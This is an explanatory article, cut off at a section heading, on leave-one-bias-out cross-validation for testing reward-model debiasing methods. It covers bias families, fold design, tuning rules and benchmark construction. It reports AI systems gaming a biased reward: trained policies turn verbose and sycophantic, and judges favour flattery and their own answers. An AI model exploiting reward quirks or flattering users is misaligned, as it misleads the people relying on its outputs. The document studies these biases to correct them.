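# Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation for reward model debiasing methods

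## What reward model biases are and why a whole family is withheld

Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation tests methods for removing biases from reward models, which score the quality of a language model's responses. These scores also depend on things other than quality, such as a response's length, its layout or whether it compliments the user. Researchers have proposed many corrections, but they usually test each one on the same biases they designed it to remove. Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation tests it on biases that had no part in its design. The name comes from leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard statistical technique in which an analyst sets aside one piece of the data, fits a model to the rest, tests the model on that piece, and repeats this for every piece. In the leave-one-bias-out version, each piece is a whole family of biases.

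### Reward models and generative judges

Developers train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people (or another model) which response is better, and fit a language model that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response that people chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. The model gives the observed choice the probability

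$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when the rejected response scores 2 points higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 means little without another response to the same prompt to compare it with.

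This loss doesn't depend on why a response won, so if annotators tended to choose answers with bullet points, scoring bullet points higher lowers the loss. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such tendencies in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one exaggerated feature. Across five such features, people slightly preferred the response without the feature (an average correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their preference), while a strong reward model tended to prefer the response with it (+0.36).

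A generative judge also evaluates responses. It is a language model prompted or trained to compare or grade them in text, often giving its reasons. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe the two common set-ups, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or grades one answer against set criteria. A reward model normally reads one response at a time and returns only a number, which suits it to training.

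Much of the research on bias concerns generative judges, and its findings do not necessarily apply to reward models. For example, when Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the generative judges picked the more flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time. People picked it about 50% of the time, and the reward models came close to that rate.

### What counts as a bias

A bias is a systematic effect on a response's score from a feature that does not change the response's quality. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines bias by starting from the requirement that a verdict depend only on the responses' task-related quality. There is a bias when the verdict shifts systematically with an irrelevant attribute while quality stays fixed. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary error. Suppose an answer gives the square root of 36 as 7. A model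 that scores it highly because the model is weak at arithmetic has made an error, whereas a model that scores it highly because of the bold heading above the answer has a bias, which better arithmetic alone would not remove.

The difficult part of the definition is "does not change the quality", especially for lists. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured the list-formatted version of an answer 89.5% of the time, but people mostly favoured it too. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, against more than half for jargon and for vagueness. The effect of a list also depends on the prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) measured how much a list added to the score that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, gave to a response. The average gain was 0.02 over a broad mix of prompts,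 which is indistinguishable from zero, but it was 2.30 on requests for how-to guides, where a numbered list may well be the better format.

For this reason Wang and colleagues call a feature a bias only when the reward model gives a higher score to the version of a response that has it and a separate judge prefers the version without it. Their judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so any biases it has affect which features count as biases. A human majority is probably the safer reference, though it costs more. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature.

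Five families of bias recur in this literature. In the table, the examples of length, list formatting and sycophancy follow Bharadwaj and colleagues, and those of position and self-preference follow Ye and colleagues.

| Bias family | Example |
|---|---|
| Length | A one-line answer about the benefits of exercise grows into a long sentence that makes the same point, and its score rises. |
| List formatting | The same benefits appear as a numbered list instead of a sentence, and the score rises. |
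| Sycophancy | The answer opens by telling the user how insightful the question is, and the score rises. |
| Position | Two answers swap places, and the verdict goes to whichever stands first. |
| Self-preference | A judge ranks an answer higher when the judge's own model wrote it. |

Recent models still show all of these in some form. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model picked it far more often when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above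 a padded correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for verbosity in training.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

Position bias and self-preference make most sense for a judge, so they need some adapting for reward models. The order of two responses cannot affect a reward model that scores them separately, but the position of an option within a single text can. Fein and colleagues found deviations of 2 to 28% depending on whether the correct option came early or late.

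Self-preference in judges is easy to overstate, because a model that always ranks itself above a much weaker rival may simply be right (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight current models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges showed this tendency. The nearest equivalent in a reward model is a score that rises or falls with the writing style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues found only a weak effect of this kind, with correlations averaging about 0.1 in magnitude and some between 0.2 and 0.4 for individual language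 models.

### Why a biased score matters

Developers mostly use a reward model's scores to train a language model, called the policy. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The policy therefore learns to produce more of whatever the scores wrongly favour, whereas a bias in a reward model used only to rank finished answers would just make some rankings wrong.

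In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two policies against an unmodified 7-billion-parameter reward model. Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 to 331 words and its rating for unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74, while rated quality barely moved (4.24 to 4.29 on a ten-point scale). Llama-3.2-3B's average response grew from 301 to 318 words, its verbosity rating rose from 0.66 to 0.70, and its sycophancy rating rose from 0.06 to 0.11. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training with an edited version of the same reward model, responses averaged 285 and 291 words, and sycophancy fell below its starting point in both policies. Only the reward had changed, so it is the likely cause of these differences. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave the ratings, so the small changes in sycophancy deserve some caution, but the word counts do not depend on a judge.

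### Three claims that a test can support

Suppose a team fine-tunes a reward model on pairs in which a padded answer loses to its concise original, and afterwards padding no longer raises scores on the team's test set. How much the team has learned from this result depends on what was in the test set.

The test set may have held new examples of the same bias, such as different questions with answers padded in the same way. Success then means that the model did not just memorise its training pairs. Tests that researchers call "out-of-distribution" can be of this kind. Fein and colleagues derived a correction for length from school mathematics answers and tried it on a general benchmark. In the older model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. This result is useful because mathematics solutions look little like ordinary chat, but the bias was length in both cases.

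A harder test uses a new variant of the same bias. If the training answers were padded with redundant phrases, the test answers might open with a long preamble or repeat their conclusion three times. A model that passes has probably stopped rewarding padding in general, rather than just learned to mark down a few stock phrases.

The hardest test uses a family of biases withheld from the method. Here the team would run its model, trained only on padded answers, on flattering ones. The flattering and plain versions should be the same length. Compliments add words, so a model that had only learned to prefer short answers could otherwise appear to have stopped rewarding flattery.

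It is hard to predict how fine-tuning a reward model against padding will affect its bias towards flattery. The score might come to depend more on content in general, in which case flattery should also raise it less. Or the model might only learn a rule about length, which would leave the flattery bias unchanged. The flattery bias could also get worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere, and Fein and colleagues suggest a reason: the irrelevant features in preference data correlate with quality and with one another, so a model that can no longer use one of them may rely more on another.

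There is also some direct evidence that length and sycophancy need different treatment. Fein and colleagues' length correction removes one direction from the reward model's internal representation. When they built the same kind of correction for sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making something else worse. If even a correction designed for sycophancy struggles with it, a method's success on padded answers is very weak evidence that it will work on flattering ones.

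This is why the tester withholds a whole family. If a team trains on answers that praise the user's question and withholds only answers that endorse the user's opinion, it has still trained on sycophancy, so its test covers only a new variant of that family.

Performance on an unfamiliar family matters because the list of known biases is incomplete. Liu and colleagues note that existing methods for editing a reward model need someone to specify the bias in advance. Their own method selects the corrections a new dataset needs, but only from a predefined set of attributes. Researchers also keep finding new biases. Wang and colleagues had language models propose and refine candidate biases, and found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher score to a response with triple spaces between the words. This discovery was partly luck, because one sampled response contained a typo and the search moved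 on from it to other typographical oddities. The same reward model also favoured invented details in answers about events that never happened. *RewardExplainer* (2026), another automatic search, produced six candidate mechanisms that are more specific than broad labels such as length or confidence.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bias of this kind that went unnoticed in a deployed product. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other responses to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and two thirds of the mentions of "goblin", but mentions also rose in responses without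 it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Tests for biases toward length, lists or flattery would probably not have caught this one.

Leave-one-bias-out cross-validation is meant to estimate how well a debiasing method would work against a bias that nobody has identified. Developers build the method without access to one family of biases, test it on that family, and repeat the process until every family has been withheld once. Each withheld family is an imperfect substitute for an unknown bias, because families such as length and flattery are on the list only because people noticed them. A method that corrects for both might still leave a reward model that favors triple spaces.

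## Running the rotation step by step

To run the procedure, a team needs several families of bias, with training pairs and test pairs for each, and a debiasing method whose settings it can vary. Suppose the families are length, list formatting, sycophancy, position and self-preference, and the method has six candidate settings (three correction strengths at each of two learning rates). The team then works through seven steps.

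1. Before training anything, write down the method, the six settings, the rule for choosing between them and the score that will count at the end.
2. Withhold one family. In the first fold this might be sycophancy.
3. Choose a setting using only the other four families.
4. Retrain the reward model with that setting on all four permitted families, three times with different random seeds.
5. Score the three models once on the sycophancy test pairs. Score a control model on the same pairs. It has had the same amount of further training, but without the debiasing ingredient.
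6. Return sycophancy to the pool, withhold the next family, and repeat steps 3 to 5. Stop when each family has had its turn.
7. Report the result of every fold, and then combine the five results into a summary.

In step 5, "once" means exactly once. If the team sees a poor result on sycophancy, changes the method and scores the new version on sycophancy again, the first result has influenced the method, so sycophancy is no longer held out.

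Step 7 calls for every result because results can vary widely across folds. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) compared two ways of choosing settings for image classifiers on 14 withheld kinds of image. The average difference was about 0.1 percentage points, but the new way scored 2.7 points higher on one kind of image and 4.3 points lower on another. A team that had withheld only one of these two kinds could have reported a clear success or a clear failure.

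### Where the design comes from

The rotation comes from domain generalisation, the branch of machine learning concerned with predicting well on kinds of data absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) credits the set-up to Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011). PACS, a standard dataset in the field, shows the same seven classes of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a classifier on three of these styles (the "domains") and test it on the fourth, repeating the process until each style has been the test set once.

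Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran this rotation for nine algorithms on seven image datasets. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. Eight of the algorithms used techniques for coping with new domains, while the ninth trained on all the permitted data together. None of the eight beat the ninth's average by more than one point. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, partly because they compared their algorithms with weaker versions of ordinary training. A debiasing team could likewise overstate its method's gains if its control model gets less training or less careful tuning than the debiased one.

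Researchers in other fields use the rotation too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies it to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, withholding one dataset at a time. *REVELIO* (2025) applies it to models that estimate how much load a task places on a person. When driving was the withheld domain, the model scored an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on more domains did not generally help. A model trained on several domains significantly beat the best single-domain model in only one of eight comparisons. Training against four families of bias may therefore not help with a fifth.

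The *REVELIO* experiments also separated the variety of the training data from its quantity by cutting the multi-domain training set to the size of a single-domain one. A rotation over biases similarly needs to use the same number of training pairs in every fold. Otherwise, if length has 5,000 training pairs and self-preference has 500, the fold that holds out length trains on far less data than the others, and a poor result there might only reflect the smaller training set.

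Withholding a bias such as sycophancy removes only the training pairs that would correct it, unlike withholding an image style such as sketches, which removes every sketch from training. The ordinary preference data stay, along with any tendency of the annotators to choose flattering answers, so the reward model can still learn the bias. The test requires this because an unknown bias would also be in the preference data with nothing aimed at correcting it.

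### Choosing settings without the held-out family

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the natural way to choose a setting is to pick the one that works best on the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and compare three such rules.

Training-domain validation sets aside part of the data from each permitted domain, pools these parts, and picks the setting that does best on the pool. In the sycophancy fold, the pool would contain fresh examples of the length, list-formatting, position and self-preference biases. This rule assumes that the held-out domain resembles the permitted ones.

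Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation withholds a second domain. Write $r_\theta^{-jk}$ for the reward model trained with setting $\theta$ on every family except $j$ and $k$, and $s(r, B_j)$ for the score of a model $r$ on the validation pairs of family $j$. When $k$ is the held-out family, the team computes

$$S_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} s\big(r_\theta^{-jk},\, B_j\big)$$

for each setting, picks the setting with the highest value, and retrains on all $K-1$ permitted families. Family $k$ appears nowhere in the sum except as something left out. This rule assumes that all the families, including the held-out one, come from one larger population of biases.

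Test-domain validation picks the setting that does best on the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an "oracle" and reject it as a valid way to benchmark. They include it to see how much a better selection rule might improve results, and they limit it to 20 evaluations on the test domain per algorithm, with no early stopping.

Their results on Colored MNIST show how much oracle selection can inflate a method's score. The images are handwritten digits, and the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between training and test. Invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm designed for such misleading links, scored 70.2% with oracle selection, against 58.5% for ordinary training. With training-domain validation the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%, so the whole advantage had come from choosing settings on the test data. A reward model bias is also a misleading link between a feature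 and a label, so oracle selection can probably inflate debiasing results too.

The strength of a debiasing correction can determine whether it helps or hurts. Fein and colleagues varied the strength of a correction for overconfidence and measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model favoured in an answer and whether the answer was correct. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength but fell to 0.01 at 1.5 times full strength. For an AllenAI model, half strength raised it from 0.27 to 0.33, but full strength cut it to 0.10. A team could use these figures to pick the best strength for each model and report two improvements, but it could not tune the strength this way for a bias it had no way to measure.

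Whichever rule the team uses, the score $s$ has to include ordinary accuracy as well as bias, because a reward model that gives every response the same reward has no biases but cannot tell good responses from bad ones.

### The outer test and the inner rule

"Leave-one-domain-out" can refer to the outer rotation, which is the test itself, or to one way of picking settings within a fold. A team can combine the outer rotation with any inner method, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did with each of their three, so evidence against the inner use of leave-one-domain-out is not evidence against the outer test.

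The evidence for the inner version is weak, although it seems to suit the outer one because both test on an unfamiliar family. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy when they chose settings this way and 67.0% when they used training-domain validation. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST (34.2% against 52.0%). Over the other six datasets, the averages are 68.7% and 69.5%.

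Colored MNIST has only three domains, so withholding two leaves just one for training the inner models. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) give this loss of training data as a reason to avoid the inner version when there are few domains. They also see a danger in training-domain validation, because when a misleading correlation is strong, very high accuracy on the training domains often goes with low accuracy on a new one.

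Zaveri's more recent test compared two rules for choosing among 64 settings for each withheld domain. The first rule took the setting with the best pooled validation result on the permitted domains. The second shortlisted the best 16 by that measure, then chose among them using an inner leave-one-out score that also penalised uneven results. The second rule scored 0.097 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Its choice had the better leave-one-out score in all 14 cases but did better on the withheld domain in only five.

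These experiments used image classifiers, except for a preliminary one by Zaveri that included product reviews, so they are weak evidence about reward models. Pooled validation seems a reasonable default because it takes less compute and has performed at least as well so far. The inner leave-one-out rule may still be worth using when the method can overfit to particular biases, since pooled validation would favour a setting that only learns the four permitted families very well.

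A team that has a sixth family of bias could instead use it for tuning in every fold and never report it as held out. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) similarly reserved one environment purely for choosing settings in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*.

### Counting the training runs

The choice of rule largely determines the cost. The table assumes five families, six settings and three final seeds.

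| How the team chooses settings | Training runs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| It fixes one setting in advance | 5 × 3 | 15 |
| Pooled validation | 5 × (6 + 3) | 45 |
| Inner leave-one-out | 5 × (6 × 4 + 3) | 135 |
| Inner leave-one-out with shared models | 10 × 6 + 5 × 3 | 75 |

With inner leave-one-out, each fold trains each of the six settings four times, leaving out a different permitted family each time, for 24 runs. It then trains three final models, which brings the total to 27 runs per fold and 135 across the five folds.

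Nearly half of these runs are duplicates. In the sycophancy fold, the team trains a model without length or sycophancy and scores it on length to help choose a setting. The team can reuse that model in the length fold by scoring it on sycophancy, because the three training families are the same. Five families form ten pairs that can share models this way, so 60 inner runs are enough, and the 15 final models bring the total to 75. For $K$ families, $S$ settings and $R$ final seeds, sharing reduces the number of runs from $K[(K-1)S + R]$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}K(K-1)S + KR$.

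Sharing inner scores across folds lets anyone who looks at the full grid see results on sycophancy before the sycophancy fold is finished. It is safer to have a script choose the setting for each fold without showing anyone the other scores. Sharing also makes the folds more dependent on one another, which affects the uncertainty across them.

The count of 60 allows one seed per inner model, which may be too few. When Zaveri retrained the same setting with different seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy on the withheld domain was typically 2.3 points on one dataset and 1.2 on another. In 11 of the 14 cases, the seed determined which of the two chosen settings looked better. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a more careful practice of running three seeds for every configuration and choosing by their average validation accuracy. Doing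 this for the inner models would raise the total from 75 runs to 195.

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), training one reward model with the paper's debiasing method took about 67 minutes on eight GPUs. At that speed, 75 runs take three and a half days and 135 take a little over six. The control models add at least three runs. They use no bias family, so every fold can use the same three if all the folds train for the same number of steps.

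### What the team must withhold

Withholding a family means withholding everything the team made or chose using that family. The table lists the main items, with length as the held-out family.

| Item | How it could bring length into the fold |
|---|---|
| Training pairs | A padded answer loses to its concise original. |
| Rewriting prompts | A language model produces "varied" versions of each answer, and its instructions mention longer and shorter ones. |
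| Rubrics | The instructions for labelling pairs warn against rewarding long answers. |
| Validation data | The set for comparing settings contains padded answers. |
| Early stopping | The team ends training when length bias stops falling. |
| Tuning | The team sets the strength of the correction by the correlation between score and length. |
| General benchmarks | The team picks a model by a benchmark in which wrong answers are often the longer ones. |
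| Automatic searches for biases | The team runs the search once, on all the data, before it makes the folds. |

Rubrics and rewriting prompts are easy to overlook because they are not data in the usual sense. If the instructions for labelling a flattery pair also say to ignore length, the reward model can learn about length from the labels, even though the pair has nothing to do with it.

For early stopping, the simplest remedy is to train every model for a fixed number of steps, as Zaveri did. An alternative, used in the smartphone study, is to evaluate each model every 100 steps and keep the version with the highest average accuracy on validation data from the permitted domains.

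No team can withhold the two remaining things, the first of which is the developers' own knowledge. Anyone who designs a debiasing method today knows that reward models can favour long answers, and that knowledge influences the design even if the training data contains no padded answers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz faced the same difficulty with a dataset of digits rotated by fixed angles. They ruled out rotating the training images at random, because a researcher who knows about the rotation could use this to largely remove the problem.

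Even if a rule for choosing settings uses only permitted domains when it runs, earlier results on the withheld domains may have influenced its design. As a partial remedy, Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets and froze it before trying it on two others. A debiasing team can likewise develop its method on a few families and freeze it before rotating through families it has not yet studied.

A later analysis by Zaveri suggests that skipping this step can be misleading. Zaveri compared pooled validation with nine alternative rules, chose the rule that did best on three datasets, and applied it to the fourth, leaving out each dataset in turn. On average, the chosen rules did 0.4 points worse than pooled validation.

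The base model's earlier training also matters. Li and colleagues built their reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through two kinds of preference training. A team that starts from a finished reward model inherits even more earlier training. For example, a length fold that starts from one of the newer models Fein and colleagues tested uses a model that has already been corrected for length. The team cannot undo this, but it can score the starting model and the control model on the held-out family, and credit the method only with the difference from the control.

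### Methods that need a named bias

What a fold can test depends on what information the debiasing method needs. The simplest method, a length penalty, subtracts a fixed amount for every token in the response. Li and colleagues tried one as a baseline, with a penalty of 0.001 per token, so a response 300 tokens longer than its rival loses an extra 0.3 points. This method can't be tested in the fold that holds out length, because length is the only information it uses. A team could only apply it in other folds, such as the sycophancy fold, and measure whether flattery earns more or less reward.

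Fein and colleagues' correction needs examples of the bias. For length, they take the reward model's internal representations of verbose correct answers and of concise correct answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then remove a response's component along this direction before the model computes its score:

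$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the representation of the response and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. Without pairs that show the bias, there is no direction to remove.

*SteerRM* (2026) has the same requirement. It uses pairs that differ in style to find the internal features that respond to style, then suppresses them when the model scores a response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on separate sets of neurons for length, exclamation marks, paragraphs and one other named bias.

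For all of these methods, a fold can only measure off-target changes, meaning changes in the model's reliance on a feature that the method did not aim at. For example, a team could remove directions for four families and check whether the fifth bias shrinks or grows. Such changes seem to occur. In the neuron experiments, the correction for paragraphs unexpectedly lowered accuracy on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, and the paper suggests that corrections for different biases may interfere with one another. Knowing about these side effects is useful, but it does little to predict how the method would handle an unknown bias, because nobody could collect the examples the method needs.

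### DIR, a flexible method with the same limit

Li and colleagues' method, DIR (debiasing via information optimization for reward models), can handle many kinds of bias, but each one needs its own label. It relies on mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero when the two are independent and, unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, it also registers relationships that do not follow a straight line. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y$ and $\bar{y}$, let $\hat{p}$ be the preference that the reward model predicts and $b$ the label for the bias. DIR aims for

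$$\max\; I(\hat{p};\, x, y, \bar{y}) - \lambda\, I(\hat{p};\, b).$$

The first term keeps the prediction tied to the content of the responses, and the second penalises any connection between the prediction and the bias. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For length bias, $b$ records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly. Li and colleagues use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the first. For the second, they train a small classifier alongside the reward model to predict $b$ from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. Training alternates between improving the classifier's predictions and changing the reward model so that $b$ is harder to predict.

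This works fairly well on the biases it targets. An ordinary reward model preferred the list version of an answer 92.5% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 52.0%, where 50% would be neutral. The effect on length was smaller, with the correlation between score and length falling from 0.53 to 0.47. For sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of one response in 40% of the training pairs, usually the chosen one. They then tested the models on pairs where only the worse response began this way. The ordinary model was 82.6% accurate, and DIR was 88.6% accurate.

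They chose $\lambda = 1$ after trying seven values between 0.1 and 10 and comparing the remaining bias and the accuracy on a benchmark called RewardBench. In a rotation, each fold would have to measure the remaining bias on the permitted families only. The choice of benchmark also matters. On RM-Bench, a $\lambda$ of 10 gave a slightly better total than 1 (70.2% against 69.4%), although accuracy on the easy pairs dropped from 88.9% to 74.9%.

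Li and colleagues also trained DIR against length and sycophancy together, with a separate classifier for each. The table's first column of figures gives the correlation between score and length, and the second gives accuracy when the worse response opens with the agreeable sentence.

| Reward model | Length correlation | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.481 | 82.6% |
| DIR against length | 0.424 | not reported |
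| DIR against sycophancy | not reported | 88.6% |
| DIR against both | 0.445 | 84.4% |

The joint model improves on the ordinary one in both columns, but each correction is weaker than when DIR targets only one bias. A rotation over these two families would supply the two missing figures, which would show whether training against length changes sycophancy and vice versa.

### Methods that need no named bias

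Some methods get their information about which biases to correct from a benchmark instead of from labeled pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weights each preference pair by its measured effect on a benchmark. With these weights, the reward model gained 14.2 points on the part of RM-Bench where stylistic cues point to the wrong answer. To withhold list formatting, a team would need a version of the benchmark in which formatting gives no such cue, and would have to recompute the weights for that fold.

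*RewardExplainer* searches for biases automatically. It generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, keeps those that seem unrelated to quality, and adds each suspected feature to rejected responses while trying to preserve their content. The reward model then trains on the altered pairs. In a rotation, the team has to repeat the search within each fold.

The search may then find the held-out family on its own. Under a strict definition of "held out", the team must delete the resulting pairs, and the fold again measures only off-target changes. If the team keeps the pairs, the fold tests whether the method can discover a bias that nobody pointed out. Both results are useful if the team reports them separately. If people filter the suspected features by hand, they should not know which family the fold withholds.

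Methods with a general invariance objective suit the rotation best. They try to make scores depend only on content, without a list of features to ignore, so a held-out family directly tests whether they work as intended. For example, InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal representation while keeping what helps predict preferences, Crome trains on rewrites that change the qualities that make an answer good, and paraphrase regularisation pushes a reward model to score paraphrases alike.

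Li and colleagues' sycophancy experiment gives some idea of how well such a method can work. InfoRM had no label for the agreeable opening, yet it beat the ordinary reward model in all nine versions of the test, which varied how often the opening appeared and how often the chosen response had it. DIR, which had the label, beat InfoRM in eight of the nine. In the version described above, InfoRM reached 87.2% accuracy, achieving about three quarters of DIR's improvement. The evidence is encouraging but narrow because the bias was a single fixed sentence. Li and colleagues argue that general compression cannot guarantee that a method will remove any particular bias.

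A rotation also takes far fewer training runs for a method that uses no bias data. InfoRM has no bias pairs to withhold, so the folds could differ only in how the team chooses the settings. If the team chooses them by accuracy on ordinary preference data, it can use the same models for every fold, and six tuning runs and three final runs are enough to test all five families. Methods that train on rewritten answers can save runs this way only if the rewriting prompts do not mention any of the families.

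## Building the test sets and sorting them into folds

The simplest training or test pair is a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. For example, one version might include an invented citation that the other lacks. If a reward model gives that version a higher score, the citation is the likely cause. But changing only one feature is hard, because padding an answer can add information and removing a list can make instructions harder to follow.

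### How JudgeBiasBench makes its pairs

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that tests both reward models and generative judges. It covers 12 biases in four categories, but not self-preference.

| Category | Biases and number of test pairs |
|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length (291), authority (380), beauty (304), assertiveness (351), sycophancy (295), sentiment (397), concreteness (362) |
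| Context | Bandwagon (500), superficial reflection (500) |
| Presentation | Position (500) |
| Diversity | Gender (327), race (297) |

Authority means citations, beauty means attractive formatting, and concreteness means specific-looking details such as extra decimal places. Bandwagon is a statement that most people prefer one of the responses. Superficial reflection is a phrase between two responses, such as "wait, let me think about it", that makes the second look like a considered correction of the first.

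Zhou and colleagues draw 500 response pairs for each bias from a dataset in which people chose the better response in each pair. For the seven superficial-quality biases, a language model (Gemini-2.0-Flash) rewrites both responses, adding the superficial feature to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. For example, if the better response correctly says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 and the worse one says the opposite, the worse one cites an invented textbook in the authority version. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of a judge's initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite.

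The other categories need less rewriting. For gender and race, Zhou and colleagues add an identity statement, such as "I am a woman", to the start of the better response. For the context biases, they leave both responses unchanged and add text around them.

Rewriting can accidentally change which response is better. In one case, the user had written only "I want to argue with you", and a language model reformatted the worse reply to look more attractive. This produced a well-organised guide to productive debate, which was now the better reply. To catch such cases in the test set, Zhou and colleagues have a stronger model (Gemini-2.5-Pro) compare the two responses again after the rewrite or the identity statement. They keep the pair only if the model's choice matches the original human choice, which is why most of the sets in the table have fewer than 500 pairs.

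Two doctoral students then examined 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs. The intended feature was present in 95% of them, and the better response was still better in 97%. The results for individual biases are based on only 12 to 16 pairs each. The weakest results were for sycophancy, where the feature was present in 13 of 16 pairs, and beauty, where the better response was still better in 14 of 16.

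The filter may also remove pairs that belong in the test. It rejected 173 of the 500 gender pairs and 203 of the 500 race pairs, even though adding a sentence such as "I am a woman" leaves the rest of the response unchanged. Gemini-2.5-Pro may have already disagreed with the human choice on the original pairs, or the added sentence may have changed its verdict. If the sentence changed the verdict, the filter discards some of the pairs that show the bias most clearly, and the benchmark understates the bias. A team can tell which happened by having the same model judge the original pairs.

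Another weakness is that the superficial feature always appears in the worse response. A reward model that simply penalised citations would do very well on the authority test, even though it would also mark down good answers with real citations. This may happen in practice, since the reward models that Zhou and colleagues trained on pairs with the same arrangement were more accurate with the injected features than without them. A test set therefore also needs pairs in which the better response has the feature.

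Other benchmarks differ in which answers they alter. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, which adds length, structured formatting or a positive tone only to incorrect answers, to avoid accidentally damaging the better ones. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) alters both answers, as JudgeBiasBench does, but its authority, confidence and formatting tests use questions with known answers. Correctness then determines which answer is better, so it matters less whether a filtering model shares the bias.

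### Pairs for training

The training pairs should come from a different source than the test pairs, because a reward model could learn to recognise patterns typical of the rewriting model. Zhou and colleagues use a different preference dataset and a different rewriting model for training. They keep the chosen response and use GPT-4o to write new rejected responses that look polished but contain subtle errors and strongly show the bias.

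GPT-4o also checks that the chosen response is still better, which removes 11.9% of the new responses. A model that checks its own work may be too lenient, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with a Qwen model, which agreed in 83.7% of cases. The students found the intended feature in 87% of a sample of 100 training pairs, compared with 95% for the test pairs. Only 10 of the 14 concreteness pairs had it. If a family's training pairs often lack the feature, the method gets little training on that bias, which may partly explain a poor result in another fold.

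### Length, lists and flattery

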